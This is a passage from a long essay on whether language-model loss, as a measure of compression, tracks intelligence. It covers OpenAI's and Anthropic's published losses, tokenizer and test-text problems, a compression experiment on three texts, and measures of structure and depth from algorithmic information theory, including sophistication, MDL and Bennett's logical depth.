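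A defender can reply that whoever can solve the crime will also foresee who is lying and which alibi will fail, so the same ability saves bits throughout the book. Training text contains millions of books and articles, and small savings of many kinds add up. This seems right, but it means that a low loss reflects a mixture of deep and shallow skills in unknown proportions. A model can also predict the culprit's name without solving the crime. Its training text may include a review that gives the ending away, or it may have learned that the culprit is rarely the first suspect.

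It also matters that the compressor reads forward, because one that can see a whole detective novel could store the murderer's name first and use it to shorten the rest without solving the mystery. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve alphabetical order, meaning that if one text comes before another, so does its compressed version. Either can be constructed from the other, with an additive gap in error of at most 2.

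The equivalence between compression and prediction fails for compressors that don't process a file in order, if one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. For example, a file might contain the product of two enormous prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A compressor can store just the primes, because the decoder can multiply them, but a predictor that reads the product first would have to factor it to predict the primes. So compressing files well doesn't always imply skill at prediction, and next-token loss is the harder test.

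### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

The idea had experimental support by 2024. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues compared about 30 publicly available language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress new text of the same kinds. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. Most of the models were plain pretrained models, trained to predict text and little else.

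Du (2024) found that loss predicts performance on a range of tasks, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. But on some of the 12 datasets tested, models scored no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, so a steady fall in loss can produce a sudden gain in ability.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for loss as a measure of intelligence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that most of the varied techniques of modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of their training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to 0.76 when the models began producing new mathematics.

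These losses are in nats per token. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, 0.91 to 40%, and 0.76 to 47%. Compressed size fell by about 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by a further 16% when the loss later fell to 0.76.

Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but admits to not knowing what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The scale ranks models, but nobody can tell from a model's position on it what the model will be able to do. Thermometers were similarly useful before anyone had a theory of heat, although their makers could check in advance at what mark water boils.

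In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Their chart also shows an unreleased internal model, which they left out of the fit.

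In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an unexciting explanation for the bend, which is that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be a measurement artifact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI concedes its sample of held-out code is small.

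The timing of the bend matters more than its cause for the link between compression and intelligence. The loss fell fastest in the same year that AI models began to prove major theorems, as the theory would predict. But OpenAI was also improving other parts of its training in those months, and we can't separate the causes using 13 models from a single company.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

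The most damaging evidence came from Anthropic's chief science officer, who replied to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't capture the effects of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as scientific problems and programming. Training then strengthens the behavior that earns good scores.

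A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the loss Kaplan used for each model, along with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores for the same models on a separate public index, and the two sets of scores agree closely.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score, from Kaplan | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
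| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3, so loss alone does not measure intelligence. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the similar gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

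Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. But Epoch AI's index puts the original GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.2 at 152. Epoch AI also finds that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly. Around that time, the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

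Pachocki's word "harness" suggests the reply that later training makes use of intelligence the model already has from pretraining. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model its knowledge, later training lets the model get at that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. GPT-4o and o1 would then be like two students who have read the same books, but only one has learned to work through a problem on paper.

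When predicting the murder mystery, a standard pretrained model performs about the same amount of computation for every token, whether it is a comma or the murderer's name. A reasoning model can go through the alibis one by one before it answers. The losses in the table measure prediction without that reasoning, so they don't include what a model can work out by taking longer.

On this defence, good compression is still a foundation for intelligence, but the loss doesn't measure all of it. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much the loss misses. It covers 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It uses a simple formula to predict each model's score on Epoch AI's index from the model's release date and the loss of the pretrained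 model it was built on.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. This percentage stayed about the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other texts.

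So about half of the recent progress in these models would have happened without any improvement in compression. The other half offers some support for the compression view. But the release date in the formula stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, more time spent on reasoning and perhaps more practice on benchmark-like problems. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading laboratories' closed models.

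### Comparing one laboratory's loss with another's

A model's loss per token depends on how its developer split the text into tokens. Suppose two models each compress the same page to 1,000 bits. One divides the page into 250 tokens, so its loss is 4 bits per token. The other divides it into 400, so its loss is 2.5. The second model looks much better, although both compressed the page equally well.

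This is a problem for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their losses per token are lower. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this is not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, because dividing the total bits by the number of characters or bytes removes the problem, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that OpenAI's own curve lacks such a correction, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

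The choice of test text is harder to fix. OpenAI uses private code because models have often seen public material, or something close to it, during training. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the company's move away from public benchmarks for this reason. But Anthropic measures its loss on its own code, and outsiders can't see either company's code, so they can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Testing on code may also favor recent models, which developers have trained more heavily on code. Ivanov's results are similar for web text and code, which suggests that this bias is minor, at least for open-weight models.

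A developer could deliberately make a model's loss misleading. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, however capable it is in other respects. Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a pretrained model is still harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, short of deliberate sabotage. Kaplan worries that limits based on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to progress.

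The letter Z example illustrates a more general problem. Loss penalises a predictor for giving a low probability to what comes next, whatever the reason. A chess program that gave all its probability to the best move in every position would have an infinite loss on the chess record as soon as one of the grandmasters made a mistake, yet it might easily beat both of them. Loss measures only how well a program predicts what experts do, which is a different skill from doing better than they do.

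### The same models on three different texts

Whatever its faults as a way to rank predictors, the loss is very weak evidence of which text contains more intelligence. An experiment from July 2026 shows this clearly. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed three texts with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and with two ordinary file compressors, gzip and zstd. The texts were a megabyte of news articles from 2026, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, and *Finnegans Wake*. Greene chose the first two because they came out a year after the models did, so the models could hardly have memorised them.

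The results are in bits per byte. A byte is about one character of English, and uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte.

| Compressor | News | Encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

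All three columns rank the compressors in the same order. Every language model does far better than the file compressors, which exploit only repeated strings and common characters, and larger models do better than smaller ones. The compression view predicts this pattern.

Each row of the table gives the same models' results on different texts. The models need about three times as many bits per byte for *Finnegans Wake* as for the news or the encyclical. This is not good evidence that Joyce's novel contains three times as much intelligence. Shannon had mentioned the claim that Joyce's language compresses meaning, and a dense text should need more bits. But so would a text full of misprints, and we can't tell from the figure of 1.87 how much is due to Joyce's puns and how much to spellings that happen to be unusual. The encyclical has the lowest numbers in the table, most likely because formal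 religious prose follows familiar patterns.

The gap between the texts also depends on the compressor. With gzip, *Finnegans Wake* takes only about 20% more bits than the news. With the largest Qwen3 model, it takes more than three times as many. The largest model needs a quarter fewer bits than the smallest for the news, but only 11% fewer for the novel. Much of the news's compressibility comes from ordinary knowledge about the world and the language. A larger model has more of this knowledge, but it helps less with a book in an invented idiom.

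The textbook page and the negated page would therefore be almost equally good tests for predictors. A model that can predict the physics on the textbook page can do nearly as well on the negated page once it has seen the pattern of negation. The random page would be useless as a test, as would the encrypted page for any predictor without the key, because every sensible predictor would do equally badly on them.

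### Adding the size of the model

Greene's first table leaves out the size of the decompression program, which a receiver needs along with the compressed file to recover the news articles. If the program's size doesn't count, somebody can cheat by writing a program that contains the articles and prints them on command, leaving the compressed file almost empty. A fair comparison counts both the program and the file. Together they form a two-part code, which first gives a model and then the data encoded with that model's help.

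This makes no visible difference for gzip and zstd, because their programs are tiny. A language model's program, however, includes all its parameters. At one byte each, the 600 million parameters of the smallest Qwen3 model take 600 megabytes, or 4.8 billion bits. That is 4,800 bits per byte for one million bytes of news. Greene's second table lists 4,801 bits per byte for the smallest model on the news, 20,080 on the encyclical and 3,453 on *Finnegans Wake*. The figure for the largest model on the news is 112,001. The ranking is reversed, with the file compressors first and the largest language model last.

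The order of the texts has also changed, and *Finnegans Wake* now has the lowest figure, but only because it is the longest of the three. The model's fixed size is spread over 1.4 megabytes, compared with 239 kilobytes for the encyclical.

Even when a language model's size is added to the size of its compressed output, the model can beat an ordinary compressor if there is enough text. The smallest Qwen3 model takes up 4.8 billion bits and saves about 1.67 bits per byte compared with zstd on the news, so it needs about 2.88 billion bytes of similar articles to make up for its size. By the same arithmetic, the 14-billion-parameter model would overtake the smallest one only after about 530 billion bytes. How intelligent a model looks under this rule therefore depends on how much text it compresses, and for a laboratory that trains on trillions of words, the model's size hardly matters.

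Mahoney's benchmark applies the strict rule to one billion bytes of Wikipedia. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the zipped decoder, including any trained parameters. An entry by He took second place on September 7, 2026, with 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, using a neural network of 163 million parameters. The network is about a quarter the size of the smallest model in Greene's tables. Nobody would call it one of the most intelligent language models in the world, so its high rank looks like a serious objection to using the benchmark as a test of intelligence.

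Stored at one byte each, the network's 163 million parameters would take up more space than the whole final entry, so he trained a smaller network in advance and compressed it to 4.33 megabytes. The compressor copies two trained layers from it into twelve, which keep learning as they process the file. The decoder starts from the same 4.33 megabytes and repeats the same learning as it recovers the text, so the entry doesn't need to include the finished network. The total size under such a method is the sum of the losses over the whole file, or the area under the learning curve, plus the size of the decoder.

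A network that does well under these rules has learned a great deal from one file after starting with very little. Under Chollet's definition, that is a better sign of intelligence than a low loss after training on most of the internet. The losses that laboratories publish don't count earlier training, while Mahoney's contest counts all of it, so the two approaches favour different machines. But the contest reports only a single number. He's total of 105 megabytes includes both the data the network needed to learn about English and the world, and accidental details that no amount of learning could have predicted, such as the exact second at which somebody saved an edit.

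## Separating the structure in a text from its noise

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed separating patterns from accidents by dividing the shortest description of a string into a part for its regularities and a part for everything else.

Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of a series of observations of the planets. The positions follow from the laws of gravity and a few settings, except for small measurement errors. If the last five binary digits of each reading are error, 1,000 readings contain 5,000 bits of error and 2,000 contain 10,000, but the laws take the same number of bits in both cases. Most of the record may therefore be error, although an astronomer wants only the laws. Vitányi calls the laws the meaningful information in the data, and several proposed measures count only that part.

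### Coin flips in two parts

Suppose somebody flips a bent coin 1,000 times and gets 100 heads. Recording the results one by one takes 1,000 bits. A two-part code is shorter. It first gives a model, which here is the number of heads. That number can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so it takes about 10 bits. The code then gives the details, which specify which sequence with exactly 100 heads came up. There are about 6 × 10^139 such sequences, so identifying one takes about 464 bits.

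log2(1,001) + log2(number of sequences with 100 heads) ≈ 10 + 464 = 474 bits

Only the 10 bits describe a regularity, the coin's bias. The other 464 record which flips happened to be heads, and would differ if somebody repeated the experiment. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) points out that this split is right for most sequences with a given number of heads, but not all. If the 100 heads all came at the start, a short program could print the whole sequence without the 464 bits.

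The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen did most to develop, is to choose the model that makes the total shortest:

total = bits for the model + log2(1/P(data given the model))

With 500 heads, giving the number of heads would take 10 bits and the details 995. The total of 1,005 is more than the 1,000 bits needed to write down the flips directly, so MDL rejects the model. Giving the number of heads shortens the description only when that number is below about 460 or above about 540. MDL thus guards against mistaking chance patterns for structure. Statisticians use it to decide, for example, how complicated a curve to draw through noisy measurements. Grünwald and Vitányi cite a theorem that if one of the candidate models generated the data, two-part MDL will eventually find it.

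### Kolmogorov's structure function and sophistication

The shortest total doesn't settle how much of a description is structure, because several models can tie. For the bent coin, with small fixed costs left out:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence of 1,000 flips | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Any sequence with 100 heads | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| The same, with half the details added | 242 | 232 | 474 |
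| This exact sequence | 474 | 0 | 474 |

Each model in the table is a set of sequences that includes the one that came up. Kolmogorov's structure function gives, for each limit α on the size of the model, the fewest bits that the details can then take:

h(α) = the smallest log2|S| for any set S that contains x and has K(S) ≤ α

For the coin, h starts at 1,000 and drops to 464 when α reaches about 10. After that, each extra bit in the model saves only one bit in the details, until no details remain at α = 474. A bigger model therefore only moves noise from the details into the model. The structure is the smallest model that achieves the shortest total code length.

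The size of that model is the sophistication of the string, a name that Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s. Vitányi's version uses programs as models. If a program f prints x when given the input d, then f is the structure and d the details, and

soph(x) = the smallest K(f) for which K(f) + length of d = K(x), to within a constant

Vitányi requires f to halt on every input. Without this condition, f could be the short program "run whatever program comes next". All the information would then go into d, and every string would have a sophistication of zero. The condition excludes this program because it would never halt when given a program that never halts.

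The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed a similar idea called effective complexity, which they define as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities". *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) makes this definition precise, using probability distributions as models. The total information of a distribution E is its complexity plus its entropy, K(E) + H(E). A distribution is a good theory of x if x is a typical outcome of it and its total information is at most K(x) plus a tolerance Δ. The effective complexity of x is the lowest K(E) among the distributions that meet these conditions. Low entropy matters because a theory that allows almost anything may be simple without explaining much.

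### Why noise and repetition both score near zero

For a random string of n bits, the model "any string of n bits" needs only the length, which takes about log2(n) bits. Picking out the string takes another n bits. This total is already about as short as any description of a random string can be, so a richer model can't improve on it. The score is therefore about log2(n) bits, or roughly 12 for the random page. In Vitányi's version, the model is "copy the input", which doesn't even include the length, so the score is zero to within a constant.

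A string of n zeros also scores close to zero. Unlike the random string, it has a regularity to describe, but the description takes very few bits. A program of about log2(n) bits prints the whole string, so its K is tiny. A string's sophistication is never more than a constant above its K, because the string can always serve as its own model.

The page of pi also gets a low score. In a 1997 Web of Stories interview, *Simplicity and complexity. Complex adaptive systems*, Gell-Mann imagined someone who is given the second million bits of pi and mistakes them for noise. That person would assign the bits very little effective complexity. Learning that they came from pi would reduce the person's estimate of K from a million bits to almost nothing, but the effective complexity would still be very low.

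A string scores high on these measures only if its regularities themselves take long to describe, so a mixture of order and randomness is not enough. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, describe a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros. Its K is about half its length, but its sophistication is near zero because the model "anything, followed by zeros" is very short.

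Vitányi proves that for every length n, some string has a sophistication of at least about n − log2(n) − 2 log2(log2(n)), so almost all of it is structure. But a simple random process hardly ever produces such a string. Vereshchagin and Shen show that if a random process takes k bits to describe, its output will almost always be typical of that process, which is itself a model of k bits. High sophistication is therefore good evidence of a complicated source, while high entropy or high K is not. This seems to be the strongest reason for connecting sophistication with skill. Vereshchagin and Shen consider it a philosophical question whether highly sophisticated strings occur in the real world.

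Adriaans (2012), in *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set*, proposed a related measure called facticity. He noted that the usual measures would rank a broadcast of pure noise as the most informative programme on television. Facticity is also the size of the smallest model in a shortest two-part code, but the model has to include a marker for where it ends, while the details do not. The marker adds a little to the model's length, which favours smaller models.

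Random strings have a facticity of zero, and compressible strings score above zero but at most about half their length. The upper limit holds because, if the model were much longer than the details, a short program could swap their roles so that the longer part no longer needed the marker. This would shorten a code that was assumed to be the shortest already. So a string that is nearly all structure by Vitányi's measure scores at most about half its length by Adriaans's.

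### The textbook page, its negation and its encryption

Shannon's statistics for English allow a rough MDL calculation for the textbook page. Specifying 26 letter frequencies as precisely as 1,000 characters of text justify takes about 5 bits each, or 130 bits in total. A table of how often each character follows another has 702 free entries, which would take about 1,400 bits even at 2 bits each.

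| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All characters equally likely | 0 | 4,755 | 4,755 |
| Letter frequencies | 130 | 4,030 | 4,160 |
| Frequencies of pairs | 1,400 or more | 3,320 | 4,720 or more |

The letter-frequency model fits best, so the page's structure comes to 130 bits, none of which describe the physics. To see what a model has captured, one can draw another member of the same set at random. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a picture of rain, where the sender need only say that the picture shows rain and the receiver can place the drops. A page drawn from the letter-frequency model would have about the right number of e's but make no sense.

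Over 1,000 pages of similar text, the pair frequencies would save about 710,000 bits and take only about 7,000 to list, even at 10 bits each. With enough text, including the rules of grammar and eventually physics could also shorten the total description. Likewise, knowing the rules of chess would save roughly 570 bits on one game of 80 moves, compared with giving each move as a pair of squares, but a program for the rules takes thousands of bits. Over 1,000 games, the rules would save far more bits than the program takes. So a single page or game can be too short to contain much measurable structure, however much skill went into it.

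The negated page has almost the same sophistication as the original. If we put "it is false that" in front of every sentence on every page in the best set for the textbook page, we get a set of the same size that contains the negated page. Describing the new set takes only the few extra bits needed to state the negation rule.

Encryption works similarly, and the effect is clearest for a whole book. If we take the best set for the original book and encrypt every member with every possible key, a program for this larger set needs the original model plus the cipher, and the 128-bit key counts as part of the details. The encrypted book therefore has about as much structure as the original, plus the length of the cipher program. But an MDL calculation with letter frequencies would find no pattern in the encrypted book and would give it the same score as noise, which is the more useful answer for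 a reader without the key. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object to sophistication partly for this reason, and argue that a measure should reflect the limits of a reader's computing power.

### Scores that nobody can compute or prove

No program can compute sophistication, for much the same reason that none can compute K. Vitányi reports the stronger result that no program can come within n/(10 log2(n)) bits of the right answer for every string of n bits, even when it is given K. For strings of a million bits, that margin is about 5,000 bits.

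Mathematical proof can't establish high values of K either. Suppose some axioms allowed a proof that a particular string's K is above some number L. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves this about any string, and print that string. The program needs only the axioms, the search procedure and the number L, so for a large enough L it is shorter than L bits. But no program that short can print a string whose K is above L. Gregory Chaitin concluded that every consistent set of axioms has a limit L such that the axioms can't prove any particular string's K is above L.

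Finzi and colleagues apply this to sophistication. Because a highly sophisticated string must also have a high K, no one can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a fixed constant, which is often no more than a few thousand bits. They contrast this limit with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models. It would probably be impossible to prove that a national library contains more than a few kilobytes of structure.

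Evidence can still show that a string has less structure or more regularity than people thought. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that nobody can prove "a fair coin" is the best model for a sequence of coin tosses, but finding a much shorter description of the sequence would refute that model.

Practical MDL avoids the problem by allowing only certain models, such as polynomials or tables of letter statistics. Its scores are computable, but they depend on which models the user allows. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that such a measure can't be called objective.

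### Who decides what counts as structure

According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves noted that effective complexity is subjective because the observer decides which features are regular. Ay and colleagues give the example of two scientists who want to explain the present state of the universe. One thinks it matters that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is close to 1/137, and accepts only theories that explain this. The other treats the value as an accident. The first scientist, whose requirement is stricter, will tend to find a higher effective complexity in the same data.

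A physicist might treat the exact wording of the textbook page as accidental, while a linguist might treat its physics as accidental. The philosopher James McAllister considered this dependence on the observer a fatal flaw in effective complexity. If an object has no unique set of relevant regularities, it has no unique effective complexity, and McAllister concluded that Kolmogorov complexity is the better measure of information.

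Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, accept the argument but not its conclusion. They say the measure could have a unique value once the context of the investigation is fixed, and that it would then also be informative about that context. This is a reasonable defence of effective complexity as a tool for scientists, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much structure a page contains independently of any such context.

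Sophistication looks more objective because its definition determines which details to ignore, rather than leaving that choice to the observer. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) describes this as an advantage. Vitányi adds that it makes little difference whether the models are sets, probability distributions or programs that always halt, because the resulting scores differ by at most a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

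The tolerance is harder to defend. Both measures accept a model if its total is close enough to K(x), and someone has to decide how close that is. In the definition by Ay and colleagues, no model may qualify if the tolerance Δ is too small, while a large enough Δ makes every string simple. A small change in the tolerance can also change the score greatly. Suppose a 5,000-bit model has a total 9 bits above K(x), and a 50-bit model has a total 11 bits above it. Raising the tolerance from 10 bits to 11 then lowers the score from 5,000 to 50. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that sophistication is unstable in this way.

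Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed a fix called coarse sophistication, which *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes as turning the tolerance into a penalty. It includes each model's excess over K(x) in that model's sum and takes the lowest sum as the score. In the example, the two sums are 5,009 and 61, so the score is 61 and no longer depends on a cut-off.

As with K, the choice of programming language matters, because a very complicated model can have a short name in some languages. Adriaans calls this the nickname problem and avoids it by assuming that the length of every program's name reflects its true complexity. Such a naming system exists, but no program can compute it.

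Three years after proposing facticity as an objective measure, Adriaans co-wrote a much more pessimistic paper, *Two Problems for Sophistication* (Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, 2015). It finds many of the existing proposals unsound and suggests that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively. One possible reply is to report Kolmogorov's whole structure function instead of a single number. Vereshchagin and Shen show that several different definitions lead to approximately the same curve. In the two-model example, the curve would hardly change between tolerances of 10 and 11, even though the score read from it falls by 99%.

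### Rich objects with short programs

These measures also place no limit on how long a program may run. Finzi and colleagues give the example of two fluids mixing, which produces complicated swirls. The laws of fluid motion are short, so with enough computing time, a short program and some random starting data could reproduce every swirl. The starting data count as noise, so the fluid has very little structure by these measures.

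A short program could find perfect play in chess by searching every possible game, although no real computer could finish the search. The record of a game between two perfect players would therefore have almost no sophistication. The record of a game between grandmasters might have more, but only because of their mistakes.

The same reasoning may apply to the textbook page. If the universe began in a simple state and has developed by short laws and chance, then every book in it is the output of a simple random process. Vereshchagin and Shen's result implies that almost all such books would have low sophistication. Nobody knows whether the universe is like this, and it is awkward for a textbook's score to depend on the answer. Finzi and colleagues respond by limiting the reader's computing time, which leads to a measure they call epiplexity.

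### A long table of arbitrary rules

Even a perfect measure of structure would not measure intelligence. An office might receive 10,000 types of form and stamp each type with one of eight colours, assigned by lot and listed in a table. A clerk follows the table without a mistake for a million forms, and a log lists the type and colour of each. Without the table, the colours would take 3 bits each, or 3 million bits. The table takes only 30,000 bits and makes every colour predictable, so MDL will include this randomly chosen table in the model if tables are among the permitted models.

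The log then contains 30,000 bits of structure. A program for Newton's laws of motion and gravity takes only a few lines, and might come to 3,000 bits with the masses, positions and speeds of the planets included. By this measure, the clerk's log contains ten times as much structure as the record of the planets, even though the clerk only had to look up colours and finding the laws of gravity took some of the best scientific work in history.

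Vitányi's sophistication handles the clerk better. Its models can include the set of all logs that follow some table. A short program describes this set, and the 30,000 bits that specify the actual table become part of the details. The total length stays the same, so sophistication uses the smaller model, and the arbitrary table counts as noise. But much of what people need to learn is arbitrary in the same way. Which sounds stand for which things is largely an accident of history, so a dictionary would also lose most of its score.

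This change does not raise the score of the theory of gravity, which is low because the theory is short. Scientists usually count finding a shorter theory as progress, but it lowers the estimate of how much structure the data contain. Gell-Mann's example was the energy levels of atomic nuclei, which appear to need "lots and lots and lots of rules". Physicists believe that these levels all follow from two simple theories, quantum chromodynamics and quantum electrodynamics. When Gell-Mann gave the interview in 1997, nobody had fully confirmed this because the calculation was too long.

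## Counting the computation behind a text

The energy levels of nuclei may follow from two short theories, but somebody still has to calculate them. Mathematics is the extreme case, because everything in a mathematics textbook follows from a few axioms and deriving it is the hard part.

Gregory Chaitin's *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* treats a set of axioms as a program for listing theorems, and the time at which a theorem comes out as the length of its proof. Such a program can be very simple. It tries every string of symbols in turn, checks whether the string is a valid proof, and prints the theorem if it is. If the program stops after trying every string of up to n symbols, then

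K(all theorems with a proof of at most n symbols) ≤ axioms + search program + about log2(n)

If the axioms and the search program take 5,000 bits, about 5,020 bits are enough to specify the list of every theorem with a proof of up to a million symbols. That list would contain more theorems than there are atoms in the universe.

A textbook prints only a few of these theorems, and specifying which ones takes more bits than specifying the whole list. Specifying 300 theorems at 200 bits each takes 60,000 bits. The proofs add no bits if the book always gives the first proof that the search would find. But finding a 1,000-bit proof by blind search could mean trying 2^1000 candidates, or about 10^301. K does not count the time this search takes, a problem that parallels the scandal of deduction.

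Another program could contain the proofs and print the book immediately, but it would be about 300,000 bits longer. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, based a measure on this tradeoff between a program's length and its running time.

### Bennett's logical depth

Bennett's starting point is that the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation. The program's running time is then the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A simple version of logical depth, which *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* uses, is

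depth_c(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and has at most K(x) + c bits

The number c is the significance level. The definition needs it because a program only slightly shorter than another can take far longer to run. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a century, while another has 1,003 bits and finishes in a second. The string's depth is a century at c = 0 but a second at c = 3. The three-bit difference is weak evidence that the string took a century to compute, because random coin tosses would produce the slow program only eight times as often as the fast one. If the fast program were 40 bits longer than the slow one, the odds would be about a trillion to one. The tolerance also makes the measure less sensitive to the choice of programming language, which can easily change which program is shortest.

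Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, words the definition slightly differently. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Those s bits are assumptions added to the explanation just to make it fast.

A page of random characters has the lowest possible depth, the time it takes to print, because a program that contains the page and prints it is about as short as any other program that produces it. A page of zeros is also shallow, because its shortest program is a tiny loop that finishes almost at once.

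The digits of pi look more promising, since a short program has to calculate them. Bennett suggested in *Complexity in the Universe* that the second million digits might be deep, but noted that nobody had proved it. They can't be very deep, because an ordinary laptop can calculate two million digits in a few seconds.

Depth is a rough measure, partly because it depends on the computer. One machine might need about t² steps to simulate t steps of another, so a million steps on one could take a trillion on the other. Bennett also thinks depth is reliable only for messages longer than a few thousand bits. Single pages and games are therefore too short, as they were for MDL, and whole books suit the measure better.

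### Why depth grows slowly

The main theorem about depth is the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

To prove the first part, suppose x has a fast program p that can't be compressed by s bits, and a fast rule f turns x into y. Putting f in front of p gives a fast program for y. This program can't be compressed by much more than s bits plus the length of f, because a better compression would also give a shorter version of p. So y has a fast explanation with few added assumptions, which makes y shallow too.

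Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding one bacterium hardly changes the flask's energy but makes its contents much deeper. As the bacterium multiplies into billions, the energy changes a great deal but the depth changes very little. Similarly, writing the first copy of a textbook may take years, but printing another 10,000 copies adds almost no depth.

Negating every sentence in a book is fast, and so is undoing it, so the negated book is about as deep as the original. Encryption with a 128-bit key also preserves depth, with some loss of significance to account for the key and the cipher program. If the encrypted book were shallow, decrypting it would quickly turn a shallow book into a deep one.

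The result changes if the key is as long as the book. Bennett combines a deep string x with a random string r of the same length, bit by bit, to make a third string y. On its own, y is as random as r, so each of the two is shallow. But r and y together are deep, because anyone who has both can quickly recover x.

The law also limits the depth of a real mathematics book. People found the proofs in a few thousand years, although blind search might need 10^301 attempts per proof. The book's depth is therefore unlikely to be much greater than the time a computer would need to simulate the history that led to it.

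### Chaitin's Omega and the halting table

Some programs halt and others run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. A table showing whether each program of up to n bits halts would settle many open questions in mathematics, because a program can search for a counterexample to a conjecture and halt only if it finds one.

Chaitin found a much more compact form of the same information, a number between 0 and 1 called Omega. For a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, Omega is the sum of 1/2^L over every program that halts, where L is the program's length in bits. It is the probability that a computer halts if coin tosses supply its program.

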